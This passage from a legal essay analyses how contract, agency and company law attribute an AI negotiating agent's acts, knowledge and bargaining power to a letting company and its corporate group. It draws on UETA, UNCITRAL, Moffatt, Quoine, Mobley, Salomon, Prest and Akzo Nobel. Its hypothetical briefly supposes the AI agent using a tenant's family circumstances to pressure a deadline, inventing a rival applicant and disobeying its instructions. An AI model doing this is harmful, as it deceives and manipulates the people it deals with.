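American legislators reached a similar position in different words. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without human review. The name is misleading, since the official commentary describes the electronic agent as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. DeMott notes that neither UETA nor the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 counts an electronic agent as a person.

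Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or read its terms. E-SIGN prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, but only if the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound. Other law must therefore determine whose action it was.

UETA lets an individual undo the effect of a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must give prompt notice and must not have benefited from the transaction. A tenant who clicked on a two-year term instead of a one-year term might be able to use this rule. It would not help a tenant who understood the exit fee and accepted it under pressure.

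UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a United Nations template, has a more detailed rule on attribution. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on applies first, which can include the rules of a platform they both use. If there is none, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person need not know about each step the system takes, and an unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. For example, the letting company could not disown the discount by showing that none of its staff had anticipated it.

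Article 8 is for countries that want a special rule on unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. If the AI agent offered the flat for 115 a month instead of 1,150, the tenant could hardly claim to have taken the offer seriously. The tenant could probably rely on an offer of 1,050, even if it surprised the company, because landlords do sometimes accept a lower rent to keep a tenant.

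Under Article 10, using an automated system does not normally excuse a party from the consequences of breaking a legal rule. So if a rule protecting weaker parties forbids a landlord to charge a certain fee, the landlord can't argue in defence that software chose it. UNCITRAL's rules are not specific to consumers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) mentions that the European Law Institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

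### Moffatt v Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal has dealt with a company that tried to separate itself from its software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that customers could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but in fact the airline did not give the reduction after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and asked for the refund, which the airline refused.

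British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline also suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

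Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because a company is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work. The airline was asking for the chatbot to be treated as independent enough to be responsible for what it said, but not as a person from whom anyone could recover money.

The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy, and Air Canada said that Moffatt should have checked it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tenant in the lease example could make a similar argument about the clause on "necessary works". If the AI agent had told the tenant that the phrase meant routine repairs, and the letting company later billed the tenant for the roof, the company would have difficulty blaming the AI.

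*Moffatt* is limited as a precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada had to pay damages but was not held to a contract on the chatbot's terms. The tribunal did not have to decide what the chatbot knew or how well it could negotiate.

### Quoine v B2C2

Knowledge was central to a Singapore case about trades between two automated systems. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to buy and sell on it. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some login details, so its trading program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Because few orders were left on the exchange, Quoine's software wrongly flagged some customers who traded on credit as no longer having enough security for their loans. It then automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price still available.

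That price came from B2C2's program, which used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold ether for roughly 250 times its value. No one at either company decided to make those trades. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected this in 2020 by a majority of four to one. The majority held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of their contracts. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input, and had no knowledge of their own. The majority therefore considered what the programmer of B2C2's system had known or foreseen from the time he wrote the program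 until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price partly to protect B2C2 when data was missing, and the judges did not find that he had expected anyone to accept it by mistake.

In his dissent, Lord Mance asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. They were made at 250 times the market price, so he considered the mistake obvious. His approach is close to UNCITRAL's Article 8, under which it is enough that the other party should have known. Without such a test, a company that lets a program trade all night would have an advantage over one whose human traders notice when something has gone wrong.

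The majority's approach would be hard to apply to the AI agent in the lease example. The developer's engineers trained the model before the tenant wrote to it, and the letting company's staff wrote general instructions. Suppose the agent learns from the conversation that the tenant's child is about to sit exams at a nearby school, and uses this to set the Friday deadline. No programmer knew about the child. If only a programmer's knowledge counts, the company would be treated as knowing less than if a junior employee had handled the same conversation, even though the AI may have used the information more effectively.

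This is a weakness of treating software as an instrument. A fax machine sends its owner's message without learning anything about the recipient. Kolt observes that researchers still cannot reliably determine what an AI system "knows", so applying the rule for human agents unchanged would also create problems. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a separate rule for judging the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but the Model Law doesn't contain one.

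A court could avoid the question of the AI's mind by treating its conversations as part of the company's files. The letting company stores the tenant's messages and can read them, so it seems fair to treat it as knowing what a careful employee would have learned from them. This may matter for unconscionability, which in some legal systems depends partly on whether the stronger side knew about the other's difficulties. The approach would modestly extend existing law, and *Quoine* does not rule it out, because the majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs.

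### Mobley v Workday

In a closely watched U.S. case about AI and agency, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's tools for screening job applications unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday sells these tools to employers as part of its personnel software. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

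The agent in this argument is Workday, not its algorithm, so the court did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. The court relied on the allegation that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, including automatically rejecting some applicants (Fisher Phillips, *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*). It did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

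In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim in a collective action (Maynard Nexsen, *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*). The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint in March 2026 (cited in Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). These rulings all came before trial. The court has found Mobley's account of Workday as an agent plausible, but it has not found that the account is true or that the tools discriminated.

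A tenant could not simply copy Mobley's argument. American discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, which allowed the court to reach Workday directly. Contract law has no similar definition of a landlord, and an agent who signs with authority for a named client normally owes nothing under the contract. Still, the court looked at which tasks a customer had delegated to its supplier, instead of treating the software as equipment the customer had bought. A court taking the same approach to the lease would ask whether the developer only licenses a model or itself decides which tenants get which offers.

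### How well agency law fits

Kolt thinks agency law is useful for understanding AI agents, and so do Desai and Riedl. None of them wants courts simply to apply it to software, but they disagree about how to use it.

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to diagnose problems with AI agents. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The user doesn't say which platform to use, what the agent may sell or when it should ask for permission. A human agent would face the same gaps, which agency law addresses with rules on authority, honesty and loyalty. Kolt argues that the usual ways of enforcing such rules may fail, because an AI agent may not respond to pay or penalties and can act too quickly for anyone to monitor it. He wants new technical and legal arrangements, including ways to track what AI agents do and rules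 that divide liability among the people who build and use them.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Unlike a human agent, software does not agree to the relationship or fear being sued. They think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent and warn that giving it legal personality could weaken accountability. They prefer technical controls, especially the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. For instance, an AI agent can buy blueberries from an online shop only if the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop can impose conditions.

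They also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties with whom agents deal. This matters for the lease because the tenant is the third party. Agency law holds the company to bad bargains as well as good ones. Otherwise, Desai and Riedl point out, principals could accept the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest. But their preferred remedy protects the tenant less well than it would protect an online shop, because the letting company sets the conditions by running both the agent and the system through which the tenant has to negotiate. Disclosure would be more useful to the tenant. Desai and Riedl think that software could reliably disclose whom it acts for and what it is authorised to do, whereas human agents can lie about both.

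Other scholars disagree about whether courts should apply agency law directly. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law already covers agents who use judgment and sometimes ignore instructions, so it suits AI better than a rule designed for tools like typewriters. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful when AI is hardest to control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

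Chesterman's objection is stronger from the tenant's point of view. If the letting company's AI agent makes a promise that its instructions forbid, the instrument rule holds the company to it unless the tenant should have noticed that something was wrong. Under agency law, the company could first argue that the AI agent lacked authority. The old comparison with a machine therefore protects the tenant better when it comes to acts, although the rules on human agents are more helpful when it comes to knowledge. How courts should treat an AI agent that disobeys its instructions or works against the company is a larger problem and depends on the AI's aims as well as its authority.

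### From attribution to power

Whichever theory a court prefers, the letting company keeps the rent and exit fee that its AI agent secured, so it would be odd to ignore the agent when measuring the company's bargaining strength. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* bases a general account of agency law on the idea that costs and benefits should fall on the same person. In her view, agency law lets people act through others but stops them from escaping the consequences.

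The instrument rule simplifies this argument. If the AI agent is the company's tool, what the company can do with it is part of the company's own ability, just as a haulage firm's lorries count towards its ability to deliver goods.

The best objection is that attribution transfers acts and information, but not every quality of the person who supplied them. DeMott's explanation of how the law treats minors gives an example. An adult can use a minor as an agent, and the minor's signature binds the adult. But a minor who sends an experienced adult to sign a contract keeps the law's protection for minors, because under agency law that protection depends on the principal's age, not the agent's. The adult's act counts as the minor's, but the adult's maturity does not. A small company could similarly argue that it is still a small company even if its AI agent is brilliant.

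This objection works for rules that protect people by category. A minor has the same protection whether they are naive or unusually shrewd, and a private tenant doesn't stop being a consumer by hiring a lawyer. The objection is less convincing for a rule that compares the actual strength of two sides, because the judge then considers how much choice the tenant had and how much pressure they faced, and a skilled negotiator changes both. It is still right that attribution alone cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on the kind of rule.

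Another problem is that agency law attributes knowledge to the principal even if nobody used it, whereas bargaining skill matters only if it affected the deal. In the experiments with AI negotiators, capable models did not always get the better deal. A court would do better to examine the conversation, including what the agent claimed, how it used deadlines and whether it ever made concessions. The letting company keeps the record of that conversation, so a judge could reasonably draw conclusions against the company if it refused to produce it.

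By the same reasoning, a tenant's own AI agent would count as being on the tenant's side, unless the agent's developer influences it so much that the developer acts as a kind of shadow principal.

### The companies that agency law reaches

In the lease example, the letting company is the easy case because it deployed the agent, set its instructions and signed the lease. The offer, the discount and the Friday deadline are the company's acts under the instrument rule, UETA or the Model Law. If the case depends on actual bargaining strength, there is also a good argument for counting the agent's skill in using them as the company's.

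Owning the letting company does not make the property group its principal. Agency requires the letting company to have agreed to act on the group's behalf and under its control. To show this, the tenant would need something like a management contract in which the letting company agrees to let flats for the group. If such a contract existed and the lease did not mention it, the group could be an undisclosed principal, and the tenant might be able to enforce the lease against it.

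Shared branding would help the tenant less. The railcar case suggests that the group would not be bound just because the AI agent wrote from an address with the group's name in it. The tenant might have more success with estoppel, a rule set out in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. Under this rule, someone who carelessly lets others believe that a deal is being made on their account can be liable to a person who justifiably relied on that belief and lost out. So if the group knew that tenants took it for their landlord and did not correct them, it might be liable for their resulting losses. But the tenant would have to show more than that the group was large and owned the company.

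The developer is even further removed from the leases, since it licenses the model for a fee and the letting company does not negotiate on the developer's behalf. Like the sponsor in *Batzel*, it may benefit from the arrangement without being anyone's principal. UNCITRAL's rule does not cover the developer either, because it is the letting company that uses the system.

If the developer ran the whole renewal service and chose the offers itself, the reasoning in *Mobley* would suggest that the developer was the letting company's agent. The developer's acts would then count as the letting company's, not the other way round, so the tenant would still have a contract only with the letting company. The letting company might also count as knowing what the developer learned from the work, such as which tenants tend to accept a late offer. But a developer that serves many landlords may owe each of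 them confidentiality, and the Restatement does not attribute to a principal what its agent has a duty to keep secret.

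## When will a court look through a company to its owners?

Where agency law does not reach the property group, company law offers the tenant another, narrow route. A company is a separate legal person, so it owns its property, makes its contracts and owes its debts in its own name. Its shareholders have limited liability and normally risk only what they put in. Judges occasionally disregard this separation, which is called piercing the corporate veil. There is no such separation between the AI agent and the letting company, because the agent is not a legal person.

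### Salomon v Salomon

The leading case concerns Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer in the East End of London who sold his business to a new company in 1892 for over £39,000. He held 20,001 of its shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each. He also took £10,000 of the price in debentures, which are loan documents that entitled their holder to payment before ordinary creditors. Strikes and a slump in the boot trade soon ruined the company. Its assets repaid a lender who had advanced money on the debentures, and about £1,055 remained. Salomon claimed the remainder, which left nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

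The lower courts thought the company was only Salomon under another name, and ordered him to cover its debts. The House of Lords reversed them in 1896, in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*. The statute required seven shareholders but did not require each to own a substantial part of the company. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company existed, the business belonged to it, and if it did not exist, it could not have been Salomon's agent.

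Lord Herschell added that no one has to trust a limited company, and that anyone considering it can look up the company's capital and who holds it. That is a fair answer to a leather merchant, who can ask for cash on delivery, but it is less convincing for a tenant whose lease is about to run out. It is also an argument about unpaid debts. A tenant who finds that the letting company has only 10,000 in assets learns that a large award might go unpaid, but not how hard the landlord's side can press for an exit fee.

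### What American courts look for

State law mostly governs veil-piercing in the United States, and the tests vary, but judges tend to consider the same factors. One is domination, where the owners control the company so completely that it carries on their business rather than its own. Another is undercapitalisation, where the owners gave the company far too little money for the risks it was running. Judges also look at whether the owners neglected formalities, for example by skipping board meetings or moving money in and out of the company as they pleased. Many courts also want evidence of fraud or injustice beyond an unpaid debt.

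Courts rarely look through a company just because its owner dominates it, since every parent can control a subsidiary it owns outright. People disagree more about how much weight thin funding deserves, and the best-known dispute about it involved taxis.

### Walkovszky v Carlton

A New York taxi hit and severely injured John Walkovszky in the early 1960s. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs, and the complaint implied that each cab carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally, alleging that the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

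In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two. There had been no trial, so the judges had to decide whether the complaint, if true, would justify making him pay. Judge Fuld, for the majority, separated two arguments that Walkovszky had combined. If the ten companies were really one taxi business, the whole business might be liable for the accident, which is a form of enterprise analysis. But Carlton himself would have to pay only if the companies were dummies through which he did business personally. Walkovszky needed to allege specific facts to support that claim, such as that Carlton and his associates moved their own money in and out of the companies for their own convenience.

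The majority did not think thin funding was enough reason to look through the company to Carlton. Thousands of New York drivers owned a single cab through a company and carried the minimum insurance, and a ruling against Carlton on that ground would have applied to them too. Fuld thought the legislature should raise the $10,000 minimum if it was too low.

Fuld contrasted an earlier case, *Mangan*, with this one. In *Mangan*, a company called Terminal had its name on the sides of taxis that belonged to affiliated companies. Terminal also serviced, inspected, repaired and dispatched the cabs. The court made Terminal pay for an accident, although Terminal did not own the companies.

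Judge Keating dissented because he thought Carlton had deliberately kept the companies poor. Their only assets were the cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and valuable taxi licences that creditors could not seize. The owners withdrew the income. Keating thought the legislature had set the minimum insurance requirement for people who could afford no more, and had not meant it to protect owners whose profits would have paid for better cover. He relied on *Minton v. Cavaney*, a California case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool never had any substantial assets, and the court regarded an organiser who was also a director as personally liable. Keating would not have imposed liability on owners whose companies could not afford more insurance or had run into financial trouble.

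The majority left Walkovszky free to try again. In the 1968 sequel, also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, four of five appeal judges let his amended complaint go ahead, while the fifth still found the new allegations vague and premature. So the 1966 ruling did not make the arrangement safe for owners, but a claimant needed details about how the owners had handled the money.

A property group could copy the taxi fleet by spreading its flats across many letting companies with 10,000 each. AI makes this cheaper because ten letting companies can share one AI agent, while every extra cab needs a driver. On the majority's view, a tenant could not hold the group liable merely because each company was poor. Keating's argument might be more persuasive here than in the taxi case if no statute set a minimum level of insurance for landlords that use AI, since a judge could not assume that the legislature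 had decided how much was enough.

Neither opinion discusses how powerful the fleet was, which hardly matters in an accident case. Fuld observed that Walkovszky's injuries were the same whether the cab's owner was a lone company or part of a divided fleet. But a negotiating tenant may well be worse off against a landlord company that belongs to a group than against a lone landlord with the same 10,000, because a group with many flats can afford to leave one empty.

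### Evasion and concealment

English law is stricter. The UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013) arose from the divorce of Michael and Yasmin Prest. Michael Prest controlled a group of oil companies that also owned houses and flats in London. The trial judge estimated his wealth at £37.5 million and ordered him to pay Yasmin £17.5 million. Because he was unlikely to pay, the judge also ordered him to have two of the companies transfer seven properties to her. Three companies in the group appealed.

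Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, said that earlier courts had confused evasion with concealment. Evasion occurs when someone already under a legal obligation uses a company they control to defeat the obligation or frustrate its enforcement. A court may then pierce the veil, but only to remove the advantage they gained. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell a property for £5,250, then changed his mind and transferred it to a company he had bought for the purpose. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the original sale.

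Concealment occurs when a company hides who really did something. The judge identifies the real actor and applies ordinary law to them, without disregarding the company. Lord Sumption gave the example of a director who took a secret profit through an offshore company, and pointed out that the director would have been just as liable if he had used his uncle instead.

The court refused to pierce the veil because Michael Prest had not used his companies to evade an obligation to his wife. The companies had acquired the properties long before the marriage broke down, and his aim had been to protect his wealth and avoid tax. Yasmin Prest still got the properties, because the judges concluded that the companies held them on trust for him. He and the companies had refused to explain who had paid for the properties, and the evidence suggested that he had.

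Lord Neuberger agreed with the distinction between evasion and concealment. He thought it arguable that no English court had ever pierced the veil both properly and successfully, but he kept the doctrine for rare cases. Lord Clarke was more hesitant about the distinction, which counsel had not argued.

In the lease example, the tenant would almost certainly fail under this rule. The property group owed the tenant nothing before the letting company signed, so it had no obligation to evade. Lord Sumption saw no abuse in letting a company take on a liability that its owners would rather avoid, since "that is what incorporation is all about". The answer would change, and the case would be close to *Jones v Lipman*, if the group had owned the flat itself, promised the tenant a renewal at 1,150 a month and then transferred the flat to the letting company to escape the promise.

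### Counting resources without taking them

Asking whose bargaining power counts is closer to uncovering concealment than to stopping evasion, because the judge looks behind the letting company only to find out how the tenant came to sign.

But the comparison has limits. Lord Sumption assumed that the real actor's identity was legally relevant, so another rule must first make the owners' strength relevant. The concealment principle also concerns hidden actors, while the property group may appear openly on the letting company's website and may have had no part in the negotiation.

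Another part of *Prest* fits better. The English divorce statute requires judges to consider each spouse's "financial resources". Lord Sumption thought Michael Prest's control of the companies, and his practical ability to get money out of them, were plainly relevant to how rich he was. But that control did not make the companies' property his, so the court could not transfer it to his wife on that basis.

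The lease differs from Michael Prest's situation because he could take money from his companies, whereas a subsidiary normally can't take money from its parent. The size of the property group is therefore not enough by itself. A judge would need evidence that the letting company actually had the use of the group's resources, for example that the group's lawyers wrote the lease, or that the group paid for the AI agent or covered the rent on empty flats.

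Legal scholarship distinguishes making owners liable for a company's debts from considering them for other legal purposes. Pargendler (2024) separates *asset partitioning*, which keeps a company's assets and debts apart from its owners', from *regulatory partitioning*, which treats company and owners separately in determining which rules apply to whom. Veil-piercing is an exception to asset partitioning. Pargendler's earlier article *Veil Peeking* examines areas of law where a company's shareholders matter for other reasons, including antitrust, nationality, tax, international sanctions and contract law. A review of that article in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss new scholarship, recommends dropping the phrase "veil piercing" from debates about corporate rights. It mentions *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered the shareholders'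 religious beliefs when it let a company claim religious protection. The ruling did not make those shareholders liable for the company's debts.

English courts have sometimes treated a parent and its subsidiary as separate even when nobody was asking the parent to pay the subsidiary's debts. The House of Lords once held that a subsidiary's documents were not in its parent's "power" for disclosure in a lawsuit. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal refused to treat an English parent as present in the United States through its subsidiary there, even though the group was arguably run as a single economic unit. A tenant therefore can't argue that a group's strength counts whenever counting it wouldn't make the owners liable for a subsidiary's debts. Whether it counts depends on the rule the court is applying. A judge can decide where a company is present without knowing its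 parent's budget, but it is hard to see how a judge could compare two sides' bargaining strength while ignoring resources that one of them used.

### A parent's own conduct

A parent company can also be liable for its own actions, in which case a court doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. In the leading American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up industrial waste from a chemical plant that had belonged to its defunct subsidiary, Ott Chemical. The statute covered anyone who "owned or operated" a facility when the waste was disposed of.

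*U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) summarises the decision as making a parent liable in two ways. It can be liable for its subsidiary's activities, but only if a court can pierce the veil, and it is directly liable if it operated the plant itself. Reed Smith (1998), a law firm, emphasised that for direct liability courts must look at the parent's relationship with the facility, not its general relationship with the subsidiary. The trial court had wrongly relied on CPC's ownership of Ott and its control of Ott's board. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, an operator must manage or direct operations related to the pollution, or decisions about complying with environmental rules. The justices sent the case back partly because a CPC employee with no position at Ott had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs.

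No similar statute makes a company liable for "operating" somebody else's lease negotiation, so the tenant could not sue the group on this basis. But the method is useful for judging bargaining power. A judge would look at the group's part in the negotiation itself. If the group's pricing team set the AI agent's minimum rent and wrote the rule about Friday deadlines, the group's strength affected the deal. The case for counting its strength is much weaker if the group only received dividends and appointed the directors.

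The same test is more likely to reach the developer than veil-piercing, which concerns owners and controllers. A developer that holds no shares in the letting company may still have chosen which offers the agent makes. If it only licensed a general model, it would probably fall outside this test too, although the model's skill would still be part of what the tenant bargained against.

### How often courts pierce the veil

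The law professor Robert Thompson published the first large study in 1991. He examined about 1,600 American cases and found that judges pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them. They never pierced it to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company, and they pierced it somewhat less often when the owner was another company than when it was an individual. In 2010, Peter Oh reported a rate of nearly 49% across 2,908 cases.

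These rates make piercing look more common than it is. They cover only disputes that ended in a reported judgment, and lawyers have little reason to bring a claim against the owners of a solvent, well-run subsidiary. A rate of 40% does not mean a typical tenant has a 40% chance of holding a landlord's parent company liable.

Thompson's most surprising result was that judges pierced the veil more often in contract cases (about 42%) than in cases of tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (31%). Lord Herschell's reasoning would suggest that courts should be more generous to accident victims, because a supplier or lender can ask the owners for a guarantee or charge more for the risk, while a pedestrian can't check a taxi company's accounts before being hit by one of its cars. In Oh's larger study, the rate was slightly higher in tort cases. Thompson's result may have arisen because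 many people who sue on contracts say that the owners misled them about who would pay, which is a strong ground for piercing.

The tenant's claim for being overcharged for the roof is a contract claim, and the group could reply that the tenant should have asked for a guarantee, though few tenants could get one. A claim that the AI agent invented a rival applicant would be a tort claim with an element of fraud. Even so, under the English cases the wrongdoing must be linked to the use of the company to avoid or hide liability, and a lie about another applicant has nothing to do with how the group arranged its companies.

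More recent studies use software to classify far more judgments. In 2014, Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts argued that three policies explain all veil-piercing: carrying out the purpose of a statute, preventing shareholders from misleading creditors, and dealing with bankruptcies in an orderly way. They concluded that undercapitalisation rarely, if ever, justifies piercing on its own. They classified 1,000 opinions by hand and used them to train a program that classified 8,380 more. The program's classifications matched theirs 76.6% of the time.

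In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Douglas Barnard and Oh describe testing this theory with newer tools. They classified 1,000 opinions by hand, then combined an older statistical method with the judgments of a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to classify another 16,202. Contrary to Macey and Mitts, they found that a company's capitalisation and its respect for formalities matter. Combinations of words and phrases mattered even more, which they take as a sign that judges do not simply add up factors.

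Barnard and Oh estimate that their hand classifications were about 90% accurate and that the combined model was about 83% accurate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such errors matter less for a pattern across thousands of opinions than for a single case. A more basic problem is that judges write their reasons to justify a result, so the wording of an opinion may not show what persuaded them. Still, the finding weakens the case for using piercing as a guide to power, because capital and formalities show how well the owners looked after a company, and a powerful group can easily keep both in order.

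### AI bills and the corporate veil

Some American legislators want special rules for piercing the corporate veil in cases involving AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would deny AI systems legal personhood, forbid them to own property or serve as company directors, and void any attempt to hold the systems themselves liable. The owner or user would be responsible for harm. The bill also directly addresses companies that try to avoid this responsibility by putting their AI in a subsidiary with no money.

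Under the bill, a parent, controlling entity or "key stakeholder" would not be liable through veil-piercing for violations of the bill's rules unless the claimant proved one of three things:

- Somebody intentionally underfunded an AI-related company to evade financial responsibility for damages.
- Somebody used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
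- The parent, controlling entity or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI's development, deployment or risks while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The provision's default is immunity, so it restricts piercing as much as it permits it. It is close to Keating's dissent on deliberate underfunding, but a claimant would have to prove intent to evade. Another clause favors liability by forbidding the use of Ohio's ordinary corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm caused by AI. It is unclear how a court would reconcile the two.

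*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an official summary for legislators, describes the three grounds as the only ones on which a parent may be held liable. The bill itself limits only liability through veil-piercing. It also defines an AI system's "owner" as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates it, or otherwise exercises authority over it. A property group that controlled the letting company's agent could therefore be an owner itself, in which case a claimant would not need to pierce the veil. As in *Bestfoods*, the group's liability might depend more on its own conduct than on its shareholding.

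Two Missouri bills use almost the same grounds but from the opposite starting point. Under *HB 1462*, from the 2025 session, a court could pierce the corporate veil on any of those grounds if an AI system caused "significant harm". *HB 1769*, from the 2026 session, leaves out the reference to piercing, according to the Missouri House's summary, and would let a court hold parent companies "directly accountable". A judge might read that wording as permission to skip the state's usual test for piercing.

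When Strohacker analysed the Ohio bill in October 2025, it had not advanced since it was introduced on September 23. In Missouri, the sponsor of *HB 1462* introduced *HB 1769* a year later, which suggests that the earlier bill had failed.

All three bills are about who pays when AI causes harm. They would do little for the tenant in the lease example, who has paid too much under a contract and may not have suffered "significant harm". They also would not help a judge decide how strong the landlord's side was.

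### Why piercing is a poor measure of power

Veil-piercing depends on abuse of the corporate form, and an owner can be powerful without abusing it. A powerful owner can even face less risk of piercing than a weak one. A large group can afford to fund each subsidiary adequately, hold board meetings and keep separate accounts, all of which make piercing less likely. A struggling landlord who pays the grocery bill from the company's account runs a greater risk.

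| Situation | Could the tenant reach the owner's money? | How strong was the landlord's side at signing? |
|---|---|---|
| The group keeps the letting company's accounts properly but leaves it only 10,000 | Probably not | Strong, if the company could use the group's resources |
| The group adds 1 million to the letting company's funds | Even less likely | At least as strong |
| The group empties the company's account after the tenant sues | More likely | The same as before |
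| One person owns the letting company and its only flat, and mixes the company's money with their own | Quite possibly | Perhaps no stronger than the tenant |

The third situation also shows a problem with timing, because bargaining power has to be judged at the time of the deal, while piercing usually becomes an issue when a company can't pay. That may be years later, and piercing often depends on what the owners did in the meantime.

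In the lease example, the tenant who wins 15,000 over the roof would probably recover no more than the letting company's 10,000. In the United States, the tenant would have a better chance of recovering the rest from the group with evidence that it regularly swept the rents out of the company, or that it ran the flats under its own name as Terminal ran the taxis. In England, even that evidence might not be enough to pierce the veil.

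If a court took the property group's bargaining strength into account without piercing the veil, the group might object that this indirectly undermines limited liability. Lord Sumption stressed that people who deal with a company rely on its property being separate, and a lender to the letting company might have relied on the income from exit fees. The objection has some force, because a lender can't easily predict how a judge will assess the strength of a whole group. But the lender would lose only the benefit of a term that the letting company obtained with the group's help, and could still claim against everything the company owns.

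## When does the law count a group of companies as one party?

American courts pierce the veil mostly when owners have abused a company, and English courts are stricter. In other areas of law, judges and regulators treat several companies as one even when each has kept proper accounts and nobody has done anything wrong. Lawyers call this enterprise analysis. It starts from the business, which may span several companies.

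The American lawyer Adolf Berle gave the idea its best-known form in "The Theory of Enterprise Entity", a 1947 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. He argued that a company is the legal form of an underlying business. Courts can normally assume that the two have the same boundaries, but if the owners have divided one business among several companies, a court may use the boundaries of the business instead. Berle thought this explained many decisions in which judges had called a subsidiary a sham or an instrument of its parent. Under his theory, a claimant would have to prove that there was one business, but would not have to prove that anyone had misused the corporate form. Judge Fuld cited the article in the taxi case for the argument that the ten two-cab companies were fragments of one fleet.

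The theory is vague about where one business ends and the next begins. The property group owns the letting company, but the two may have separate staff, customers and bank accounts. The law has more precise tests for particular purposes, such as fining cartels, supporting small firms, organising collective bargaining and reviewing mergers. These tests give different results in the lease example.

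### Decisive influence in EU competition law

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", which are economic units that can consist of several companies. The leading judgment on parent companies, *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2009), concerned a cartel in choline chloride, a B vitamin used mainly in animal feed. Several subsidiaries of the chemicals group Akzo Nobel took part in the cartel. The parent company did not take part, but it owned all their shares, directly or through other subsidiaries. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, fined the parent and four subsidiaries €20.99 million and made each of them liable for the whole amount.

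The judges upheld the decision. A parent is responsible for its subsidiary's conduct if the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding for itself what to do on the market. The parent then has decisive influence over the subsidiary, and the two companies form one undertaking. When the parent owns 100% of the shares, the Commission can presume that it has and uses this influence, but the parent may rebut the presumption with evidence that the subsidiary acts independently.

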